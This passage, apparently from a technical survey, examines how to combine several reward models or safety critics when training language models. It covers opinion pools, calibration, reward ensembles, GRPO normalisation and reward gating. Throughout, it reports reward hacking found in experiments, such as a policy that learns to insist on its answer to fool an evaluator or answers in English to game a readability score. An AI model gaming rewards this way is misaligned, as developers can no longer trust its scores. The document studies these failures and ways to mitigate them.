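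For a trained policy, the natural measure of welfare is its reward. If the reference policy is uniform, log-probability equals the reward divided by β, up to a constant, and the theorems apply directly. Otherwise, log-probability also depends on how likely the answer was before training, so using it to measure welfare would favor familiar phrases.

The result about linear pools still holds for expected reward when two policies, A and B, have the same reference and the same β. If A doesn't lose from the mixture, B must earn at least as much of A's reward as A does. Since A is the unique best trade-off between its own reward and divergence from the reference, B must then be further from the reference than A. By the same argument, if B doesn't lose, A must be further from the reference than B. These can't both be true, so at least one policy loses.

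If welfare is the whole training objective, including the KL penalty, no pool can benefit anyone, because each policy is already optimal for its own objective. The most the geometric pool can do is minimize the average loss.

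## What happens when a model is confidently wrong

Suppose three safety critics estimate the probability that an answer is safe. Two of them give 0.6 and the third gives 0.001. With equal weights, the linear pool is 0.40 and the geometric pool is 0.12. The results for this case and two more extreme ones are:

| Critics' probabilities | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
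| 0.6, 0.6, 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.999999 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The last row shows that geometric pools aren't always cautious. Two critics rate the answer as probably unsafe, but the third gives it a probability of being safe so close to 1 that it outweighs them. For a yes-or-no question, the geometric pool averages the critics' log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. With three equal weights, every tenfold increase in one critic's odds multiplies the pooled odds by about 2.2, so a confident enough critic can produce any result. In the linear pool, a critic with a weight of one third can move the pooled probability by at most one third.

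If one critic gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, the geometric pool takes that value, whatever the other critics give. If one critic gives 0 and another gives 1, the pool is undefined. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, suggest avoiding this conflict by keeping every probability between 0.001 and 0.999. This would also limit the influence of extreme scores. The second row of the table would give 0.12 instead of 0.013, and the third would give 0.88.

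The geometric pool's sensitivity to a confident critic is a fault only if the critic is wrong. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, of the answers it gives a 0.1% chance of being safe, one in a thousand is safe. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* considers two calibrated forecasters, one giving an outcome a 0.1% chance and the other 50%. The linear pool is about 25% and the geometric pool about 3%. If the 50% reflects no evidence either way, the best estimate is 0.1%, and the geometric pool is much closer to it.

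A critic that is calibrated on ordinary answers may not be calibrated on a trained policy's answers. Suppose a critic gives many answers a 99.9% chance of being safe, and 999 in 1,000 of them are. Training a policy to raise the critic's score may teach the policy to write answers like the one in 1,000 that is unsafe. The same critic would then be wrong about most of the policy's answers.

### Why averages are underconfident

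Linear pools limit the damage from an extreme score, but they can make the combined forecast underconfident. In 2010 the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated if the forecasts differ, because its probabilities stay too close to the overall average.

For example, suppose half of all answers are safe. Critic 1 gives every answer a 50% chance of being safe. Critic 2 gives half of the answers 90% and the rest 10%. Both are calibrated. The equal-weight linear pool gives each answer 70% or 30%, but the answers it gives 70% are safe 90% of the time.

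The general proof is short. Let Y be 1 if an answer is safe and 0 if it isn't, and let P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ be the pool. The covariance of a calibrated forecast with Y equals the forecast's own variance. Using this for p₁ and p₂ gives

Cov(Y, P) − Var(P) = w₁w₂ × the average of (p₁ − p₂)².

The left side would be zero for a calibrated pool, but the right side is positive unless the two forecasts always agree. The pool therefore varies too little, and the shortfall grows as the forecasts disagree more. In the example, the covariance is 0.08 and the variance is 0.04, so the true frequency is twice as far from 50% as the pooled forecast.

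*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* also finds that linear pools become more underconfident as forecasters become more diverse. It proposes dropping the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. With three critics, this leaves only the middle score, so the rows of the table above would give 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. This removes the influence of a confidently wrong critic, but it also discards a correct warning that only one critic gives.

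The geometric pool in the example with two critics is 75% or 25%. This is better than the linear pool but still underconfident.

### Extremising, tempering and learned weights

Extremising moves a pooled probability toward 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the example, squaring the geometric pool's odds of 3 to 1 gives 9 to 1, which is the correct 90%. The linear pool needs a power of about 2.6.

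Ranjan and Gneiting also proposed the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the linear pool through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with two adjustable parameters. When both parameters are 1, the pool stays the same. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that when they are equal and greater than 1, the transformation raises probabilities above 0.5 and lowers those below. Setting both to 5 turns the example's 70% into 90%. The parameters have to be fitted to past cases with known outcomes. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that the method is less widely used than the plain linear pool.

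How far to extremise depends on how much information the forecasters share. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) derive the best amount from a model of overlapping information. In the paper's 2014 version, they prove that if forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push toward the extremes is more likely to help than harm. The proof is for an average very similar to the geometric pool. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremising, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model are more like the close team.

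These results assume that the individual forecasts are calibrated. If one critic is confidently wrong, extremising makes the error worse. Squaring the odds in the first row of the table lowers the geometric pool from 0.12 to 0.017.

Tempering does the reverse by dividing a model's log-odds by a number greater than 1, called the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns a probability of one in a million into one in a thousand. If the developer tempers only the third critic this way, the geometric pool in the second row rises from 0.013 to 0.12. A developer can fit the temperature to cases with known outcomes, but one temperature corrects only a model's general overconfidence. A critic that is usually right when it is confident but occasionally very wrong would get a temperature close to 1.

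Extremising a geometric pool multiplies all its weights by a number greater than 1, and tempering every model multiplies them by a number less than 1. Fitting the weights to past outcomes, without requiring them to sum to one, can therefore make either adjustment. Allard and colleagues prove that if a geometric pool of this kind is calibrated, its weights must solve the equations for maximum likelihood, the method that chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. In their simulations of two common geological models, geometric pools predicted best and linear pools worst.

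Learning the weights as predictions arrive is riskier. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* shows how a single error can ruin a geometric pool under the logarithmic scoring rule. Suppose an algorithm that runs for T rounds starts by giving expert 1 a weight of at least one half. In the first round, expert 1 gives the actual outcome a probability of e^(−T), and expert 2 gives it 50%. Expert 2 then predicts every later round perfectly. The pool loses at least about T/2 in the first round, while expert 2 loses 0.69 over all T rounds, and no later change to the weights can make up the difference.

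A linear pool doesn't have this problem, because it always gives the outcome at least wᵢ times the probability that expert i gives it. With three equally weighted experts, the pool's loss can exceed the best expert's by at most log 3, or about 1.1.

The paper restores a guarantee for geometric pools by assuming that the experts are calibrated, or at least that none of them understates a probability by more than a constant factor. Over T rounds, its algorithm's expected total loss then exceeds that of the best fixed weights by an amount proportional to √T log T, so the average excess per round shrinks to zero. The paper supports the assumption by citing evidence that modern neural networks are often calibrated. That evidence is less relevant to reward models, because training a policy against them changes which answers they score.

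### Reward ensembles for a single objective

A reward ensemble is a set of reward models trained to measure the same thing, such as helpfulness. Developers usually use one to reduce reward hacking, on the theory that an answer that exploits a mistake in one model won't exploit the others. But if the developer averages the rewards, one very high reward can outweigh several moderately low ones. The log-sigmoid rule limits this, and a developer can also combine the models more conservatively.

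Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for an ensemble r₁, …, rₙ:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the rewards
- the variance penalty, which is the mean minus k times the variance of the rewards, for some positive number k.

Suppose that answer A has a reward of 0 from each of five models, and that four of the models rate answer B correctly while one makes a large mistake. In the first case below, B's true reward is −1 and the fifth model gives it 10. In the second, B's true reward is 1 and the fifth model gives it −10. The ensemble's rewards for B are:

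| Rule | One reward falsely high | One reward falsely low |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | −1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Median | −1 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, k = 0.5 | −8.5 | −10.9 |
| Worst case | −1 | −10 |

The mean ranks the answers wrongly in both cases. The worst case and the variance penalty correct the falsely high reward but not the falsely low one. Only the median ranks the answers correctly in both cases, so it would be the obvious choice if the two kinds of mistake mattered equally.

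Overestimates usually do more harm in training than underestimates. When a good answer gets a falsely low reward, the policy can often find another good answer, but when a bad answer gets a falsely high reward, training makes the policy give it more and more often. Training therefore pushes the policy toward overestimated answers, which is the main reason to prefer a conservative rule. The median also fails once three of the five models overestimate the same answer, while the worst case fails only when all five do.

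Bradley–Terry rewards contain arbitrary constants that can change how the minimum and the median rank answers, but not how the mean ranks them. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls the rewards for every prompt toward the same center.

### Two early experiments

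Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human judges, to label pairs of answers. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. They optimised a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against each ensemble in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by generating up to 12,500 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

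When the researchers kept the highest-scoring answer, all three rules improved the final gold score by about 30% over single reward models with clean labels, and by about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the mean as the search widened, but not under the worst case or the variance penalty.

In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced reward hacking but needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues also found that, with noisy labels, the variance across the ensemble members' rewards grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding answers that some of the models overrated.

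The setup favors ensembles. Flipping labels at random creates the kind of error that averaging removes, whereas human judges can repeat the same mistake, for instance by preferring longer answers. The same gold model also provided the training labels for all the models and later measured success.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models for helpfulness and summarisation on human preference data, and for factual accuracy on data about whether one text supports another. They first trained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Their accuracy on ordinary test data was almost identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

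When choosing among 16 candidate answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time, for helpfulness and for one of the summarisation tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble worked better than single models.

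Even the more diverse ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. All the members of each ensemble made similar errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the minimum score worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues had found that the minimum worked well. These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so they are better evidence about the kinds of error that ensembles remove than about which rule a developer should use now.

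### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it keeps

The formula for the optimal policy shows why a large overestimate is so damaging. Let e(y) be the learned reward of an answer minus its true reward, and let π* be the policy that training on the true reward would produce. Training on the learned reward instead gives

π(y) ∝ π*(y) × exp(e(y)/β).

If the learned reward overrates one answer by 10 and is otherwise correct, the odds of that answer against any other are too high by a factor of e^(10/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 1 and 7.4 when β is 5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the resulting loss of true reward, which depends on the same exponential term.

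If only one model makes an error, averaging divides that error by the number of models. If one of five models overrates an answer by 10 and the others are correct, the average overrates it by 2, and its odds are 7.4 times too high even with β at 1. If all five overrate it by 10, the average also overrates it by 10.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from a training process whose errors average to zero for every answer. As n grows, the true reward of the policy trained on their mean approaches the best achievable, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many models. The guarantee may be weak for small ensembles, because the constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest possible reward. With M at 5 and β at 1, that is again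 about 22,000. Averaging more models does not remove a bias they all share.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. They write each model's error as c + uⱼ, where c is the part that all the models share and uⱼ is particular to model j. If these parts are independent and the uⱼ all have the same variance, then for n models

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/n

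average disagreement = (1 − 1/n) × Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance of the models' scores for an answer. The shared error c is missing from the second formula, so disagreement can be a misleading measure of risk. Take two ensembles of five models:

| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Ensemble 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

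The second ensemble looks far more reliable because its members nearly agree, but its mean is less accurate. A variance penalty would barely lower its score. Using the lowest score wouldn't help much either, because all five are inflated. Afrin and Shihab cite Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

They also calculate how much a search can exploit the remaining error. Suppose the developer generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

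√(2v log K)

on average, apart from any constant that affects all the answers to the prompt equally. For 100 answers this is about 3.0 standard deviations, and for 10,000 it is about 4.3. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best answer in the search, is at most twice as large. Adding models lowers v, but never below the variance of the shared error.

Afrin and Shihab used up to five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The answers came from a very small model that solved 3% of the problems on a single try. On 120 test problems, the best single judge picked a correct answer 9 times, and taking the plain mean of the judges' scores did so 12 times. Taking the minimum score, penalizing uncertainty, and weighting the judges based on their correlations each did so 13 times. No rule was reliably better than the mean. Averaged over all possible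 panels, however, five judges did better than one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Because there were so few correct answers to find, the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the rules.

### Pessimistic ensembles

Some recent methods apply the worst-case rule to policies instead of rewards. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits the comparison data into separate parts and trains one policy on each, using a variant of DPO, which learns a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. The combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after a correction for each policy's arbitrary constant.

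The developer can sample from this combined policy without training it. They draw an answer from one member and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that answer, divided by the probability given by the member that produced it. If the answer is rejected, they draw again. With the two policies in the cleaning-products example, and without the correction, 31% of draws would be accepted. When the members have no likely answer in common, almost every draw is rejected. Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could then reply that it doesn't know.

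They prove that for a finite set of prompts and answers, the method can match any policy whose usual answers the data cover well. Ordinary DPO lacks this guarantee unless the data also cover answers that a good policy would never give. In their experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while the ensemble's levelled off. At their best points, the ensemble won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama-3-8B and 87.2% with Mistral-7B, while the better of two rival methods designed for the same problem won 70.7% and 82.8%. These tests used a faster approximation that takes the minimum token by token.

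Two or three members were enough. With the Mistral model and another of similar size, adding more made the results worse, because each member then had less data. Barla and colleagues' theory predicts this trade-off.

Training the members on separate data makes their sampling errors independent, but it doesn't remove a bias shared by the whole dataset. The proof assumes that judges choose according to the true reward, with random noise. If the judges consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, every member learns that preference, and taking the minimum of their rewards preserves it.

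*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that more conservative training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking when the policy later learns from its own new answers. In that second stage, the policy maximises an ensemble's mean score and quickly finds answers that some members rate too highly.

### Information from outside the ensemble

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the models' scores can reveal their shared error without further assumptions. Suppose every model gives long answers 2 extra points. Long answers may be better by 2 points, or all the models may overrate them by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, and so are the mean, the minimum, the variance and any learned weights that depend only on the scores. The developer needs some other measure of quality to tell the cases apart.

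Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show that a little outside information can help a lot. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability the evaluator gave to "Yes". At first the model served as its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed with further training even as the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and insist that no other conclusion was logical.

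Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators of different families: the model itself, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy learned reasoning patterns that most evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. The evaluators' errors were therefore not independent, even though the models came from different developers.

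Giving the evaluator the correct answers to some of the problems worked. With answers for 10% of the prompts, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Rentschler and Roberts think that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The logarithm may also contribute. An evaluator that has the correct answer can give "Yes" a tiny probability when a response is wrong, and the resulting penalty has no limit on its size. This sensitivity to extreme scores is useful here because the extreme scores are right, and a few of them can outweigh many small gains from misleading phrases.

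Answers to mathematics problems can be checked, but for open-ended writing or advice, the outside measure is usually another judge that also makes errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in this measure looks exactly like an error that all the models share. If the noise has variance τ², the variance of the shared error appears larger than it is by τ². They correct for this by using two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. They calculate the models' errors against each measure, and the covariance between the two sets of errors gives the true variance of the shared error.

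Independence is most plausible when the two measures work differently, such as an exact check and a separate judge. Afrin and Shihab kept two judges out of their ensembles and found that the two had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts. Precise estimates also need a lot of data. Even on mathematics, their guarantee was too loose to be useful with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

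The outside checks also have to cover the answers the policy currently gives. When a search adapts to earlier scores, Afrin and Shihab's bounds apply only if the models' errors remain as well behaved on the new answers as on the old ones. A developer who measures shared error once, before training, can't assume it will stay the same, because training may lead the policy to answers that nobody has checked.

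## Unequal scales and unequal difficulty in training

Even when every reward is accurate, one can dominate the sum because its scores vary more than the others' or because it is easier to earn. Rescaling the rewards addresses only the first problem.

### Why reward units are arbitrary

A Bradley–Terry reward has an arbitrary unit, as well as an arbitrary constant for each prompt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) controls the constant by pulling rewards toward zero in training.

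The unit of a Bradley–Terry reward score comes from assuming a fixed amount of randomness in judges' choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a more general model that allows other assumptions. Suppose judges typically agree 95% of the time about which of two answers is safer, but only 73% of the time about which is more helpful. The typical score difference between two answers is then 3 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, even if the developer cares about both equally.

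Many rewards don't come from comparisons. A test of whether code runs, for example, gives 0 or 1. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, average a Bradley–Terry score with predicted ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. The model that predicts the ratings learns them directly rather than from comparisons, so the two scores have no common unit.

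Suppose a helpfulness model and a safety model score four answers to the same prompt:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Sum with safety × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The plain sum ranks the answers as the helpfulness model does and puts the least safe one first. Multiplying every safety score by ten would make B win easily, even though the safety model's judgments would be the same. Putting both rewards on the same range doesn't fully solve this. *SCORE* (2025) points out that two rewards that both run from 0 to 1 can have very different distributions. If nearly all the safety scores lie between 0.95 and 1, helpfulness will still decide most comparisons.

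### Normalising each reward separately

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt. It turns each answer's reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group mean replaces the separate value model that PPO uses.

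With several rewards, developers usually add them first and then apply this formula to the total. That rescales the total without changing the balance between the rewards. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. In their simulation, two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, so the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are therefore 0.20 and 0.98, and the first reward has almost no effect on training.

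Their remedy is to normalise each reward within the group before adding:

A = (r₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + … + (r_K − mean_K)/sd_K.

Each of K uncorrelated rewards then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the advantages. In the example, the advantages for A to D become −0.03, 1.69, −0.28 and −1.39, whichever unit the safety model uses. Under ordinary GRPO, A had the highest advantage, 1.18.

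Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred the GRPO model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a model trained with each reward normalised separately. Separate normalisation also won in the other four combinations of model and language, although it usually improved readability only slightly. The two methods it was compared with used unweighted sums, so the results don't show whether well-chosen weights would have worked equally well.

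GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward in the same way, then normalises the combined advantages again across the whole batch of prompts. This keeps their size stable as the number of rewards grows. Liu and colleagues wanted to preserve distinctions that GRPO erases. Suppose two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail checks, each with its own reward, and one answer fails both. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage for passing both as for passing one.

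They also claim an advantage for GDPO when every answer has the same total but passes different checks. For example, two answers might pass only the first check and a third only the second. The separate advantages are not zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly, because each check's scores are the reverse of the other's. GDPO therefore provides no more training signal from this group than GRPO does.

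In five training runs on using software tools, GDPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without the standard deviation produced no correctly formatted answers. For image models, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that training on either a preference score or a 0-or-1 checklist alone made the other worse, while combining them with GDPO improved both.

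Normalising within each prompt discards the size of the differences between answers. If the safety scores in the example had been 0, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the normalised advantages would be the same as before, even though the answers barely differ in safety. Dividing by the standard deviation in effect gives each reward a new weight for each prompt, whereas Harsanyi's theorem requires the same weights everywhere. *DARC* (2026) also normalises prompt by prompt. *SCORE* instead takes the mean and standard deviation from its training dataset, so the relative weights of the rewards stay fixed. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) takes them from the current batch, a compromise between the two. A fixed scale seems better when the size of a difference is meaningful, as with a calibrated probability of harm.

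### When one reward is easier to earn

Equal scales don't make two rewards equally hard to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, both GRPO and GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, still dropped from 63.7% before training to 56.9% with GDPO and 54.6% with GRPO. Shorter answers may explain some of this loss, since the share of answers over the limit fell from 71.3% to 0.1% under GDPO.

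Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain this takeover with a simple model. There is a primary reward, such as correctness, and a secondary one, such as brevity, and each is either earned or not. The policy chooses between an easy behaviour that always earns the secondary reward, a hard behaviour that aims for the primary one, and a useless behaviour that earns nothing. Two numbers describe the problem:

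- The compatibility η is the chance that a response earns both rewards. It is the same for the easy and the hard behaviour.
- The primary success rate ρ is the chance that the hard behaviour earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

The possible results are:

| Behaviour | Both | Secondary only | Primary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | η | 1 − η | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | η | 0 | (1 − η)ρ | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

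Call a combining rule symmetric if swapping the two rewards never changes the result. Let c be the extra credit it gives for earning exactly one reward instead of none. The two behaviours earn both rewards equally often, so those cases cancel. In the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − η, the easy behaviour always gets c and the hard one gets it with probability ρ. The easy behaviour's lead in expected reward is therefore

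(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × c.

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1 and c is above zero. Suppose η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and the rule is a plain sum. The hard behaviour earns the primary reward 91% of the time and the easy one 10%, but the hard behaviour has the lower expected total, 1.01 compared with 1.10.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the easy behaviour from any starting point, even if the policy initially prefers the hard one. The proof covers every symmetric rule with a positive c, provided that earning another reward never lowers the total. It follows the average training update, so it leaves out sampling noise, and it also omits the KL penalty. Under the standard objective, where β sets the strength of that penalty, a lead of 0.09 multiplies the odds of the easy behaviour by only 1.09 when β is 1, but by about 8,000 when β is 0.01.

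Whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. A developer who really values brevity and correctness equally should accept the easy behaviour. If the true values are w_P for the primary reward and w_S for the secondary, the hard behaviour is better only when ρ × w_P exceeds w_S.

### Products and small weights in the same model

With a pure product, a response gets no credit for earning only one reward, so c is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The two behaviours have the same probability η of earning both rewards, so they get the same expected score. If η is zero, every response scores zero and there is no training signal.

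Adding a small floor to each reward, as *OneTrans-GSR* does, brings the problem back. With a floor of 0.0001 on 0-or-1 rewards, the equal-weight geometric mean is 0.01 for one success and 0.0001 for none. This credit is tiny but positive and symmetric, so the theorem applies. The log-sigmoid rule of Wang and colleagues also stops protecting weak objectives when the rewards are only 0 or 1. Each success then adds the same amount to the total, so GRPO treats the rule exactly like a plain sum.

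Giving the secondary reward a smaller weight breaks the symmetry, but GRPO can cancel the change. Suppose all eight answers to a difficult problem are wrong and two are short. The short ones get a reward equal to the secondary weight, and the rest get zero. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight, so each short answer gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. In Li and colleagues' calculations with ρ at 0.3 and no compatibility, training from an unfavourable start led to the easy behaviour even when the secondary weight was one thousandth of the primary one.

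Without that division, training favours the hard behaviour whenever the ratio of the secondary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. Li and colleagues tested this version of GRPO on language models only with equal weights, and it failed as predicted. A small secondary weight might have worked on all but the hardest problems.

The theorem doesn't cover separate normalisation, which doesn't compute the advantage from a single combined reward. In the idealised model with ρ at 0.9 and groups of eight, training with separate normalisation can keep the hard behaviour if η exceeds about 0.18 and the policy starts close enough to that behaviour. At lower values of η, it also ends at the easy behaviour.

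### Paying the secondary reward only after the primary

Li and colleagues' remedy, called trust-anchored gating, uses the reward

R = P × (1 + λS) / (1 + λ),

where P and S are the primary and secondary rewards and λ is positive. With λ = 1, a response gets 0 if it fails the primary check, 0.5 if it passes only that check, and 1 if it passes both. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the primary reward alone, and as λ grows, it approaches the pure product. They prove that for every positive λ, their idealised training converges to the hard behaviour, as long as ρ is above zero and η below 1.

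Other developers had already used simpler gates. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers. With this change, DeepSeek-R1-7B trained with GDPO scored 57.7% on AIME, compared with 53.1% without it and 55.4% before training. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. *What Broke & Why* describes a smooth gate for a search agent. It multiplies the points for citing evidence, saving money and avoiding repetition by F × σ(F), where F measures how closely the answer matches the correct one. The agent therefore gets none of these points when F is zero.

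The developer still has to choose the primary reward. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone, for 300 steps in their experiments, then measuring the KL divergence per generated token from the trained policy to the original model. The reward with the smallest divergence becomes primary. They reason that a reward with a shortcut pulls the model toward text it would almost never have written before. In their tests on Qwen models, training on the secondary reward produced 2.8 to 23 times as much divergence as training on correctness, so correctness always became the primary reward. Measuring the divergence from the original model to the trained policy worked much less well, because the original model's text rarely contains the shortcut.

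This rule seems an unreliable way to find out what matters. A reward that gave every answer the same score wouldn't change the model at all, so the rule would select it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee agreement with the developer's true aims. In most applications, the developer knows which reward comes first and can specify it.

### How gating performed

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on difficult mathematics problems with a limit of 512 tokens. The secondary reward was either for answers under 200 tokens or for a negative final answer, which was correct for only about 5% of problems. The second imitates a flaw in a grader. The table shows pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct, for Qwen3-4B:

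| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Negative answer: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 90% correctness, 10% secondary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Each reward normalised (MO-GRPO) | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every method except gating and training on correctness alone produced a model that guessed an answer in about nine tokens. Gating lowered pass@4 by 5 points but shortened the answers by 44%. With the negative-answer reward, the 90–10 weighting worked on this model, but on the smaller one pass@4 collapsed to 0.040, so a weighting that works for one model may fail for another.

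The minimum of 0-or-1 rewards equals their product, so the idealised model predicts indifference. Training probably favoured guessing in the real model because a nine-token guess was right about 20% of the time, whereas the original model gave a short, correct answer only 0.3% of the time.

Li and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the equal-weight sum. A coefficient of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse, and a coefficient of 1 left the models hardly more accurate than before training. They reported no results for coefficients in between, some of which might prevent the collapse and still let accuracy improve.

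The brevity results partly reflect a difficult setup. Before training, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 497 tokens, close to the limit, and its pass@4 was only 0.076, so even the collapsed models beat it. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the larger Qwen3-30B did much better under the equal-weight sum, with a single-attempt accuracy of 0.579, against 0.663 with gating and 0.708 with correctness alone. But with the negative-answer reward, the sum matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell to 0.044.

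Gating worked less well on Llama models with the brevity reward. Training on correctness alone gave both the 3B and 8B models a single-attempt accuracy of 0.766, but with gating the 3B model scored 0.657 and the 8B model 0.627. Some ungated methods scored between 0.55 and 0.62. In programming, where the secondary reward was for fast code, gating preserved Qwen3-4B's pass@4 at 0.595, while summing the rewards lowered it to 0.350.

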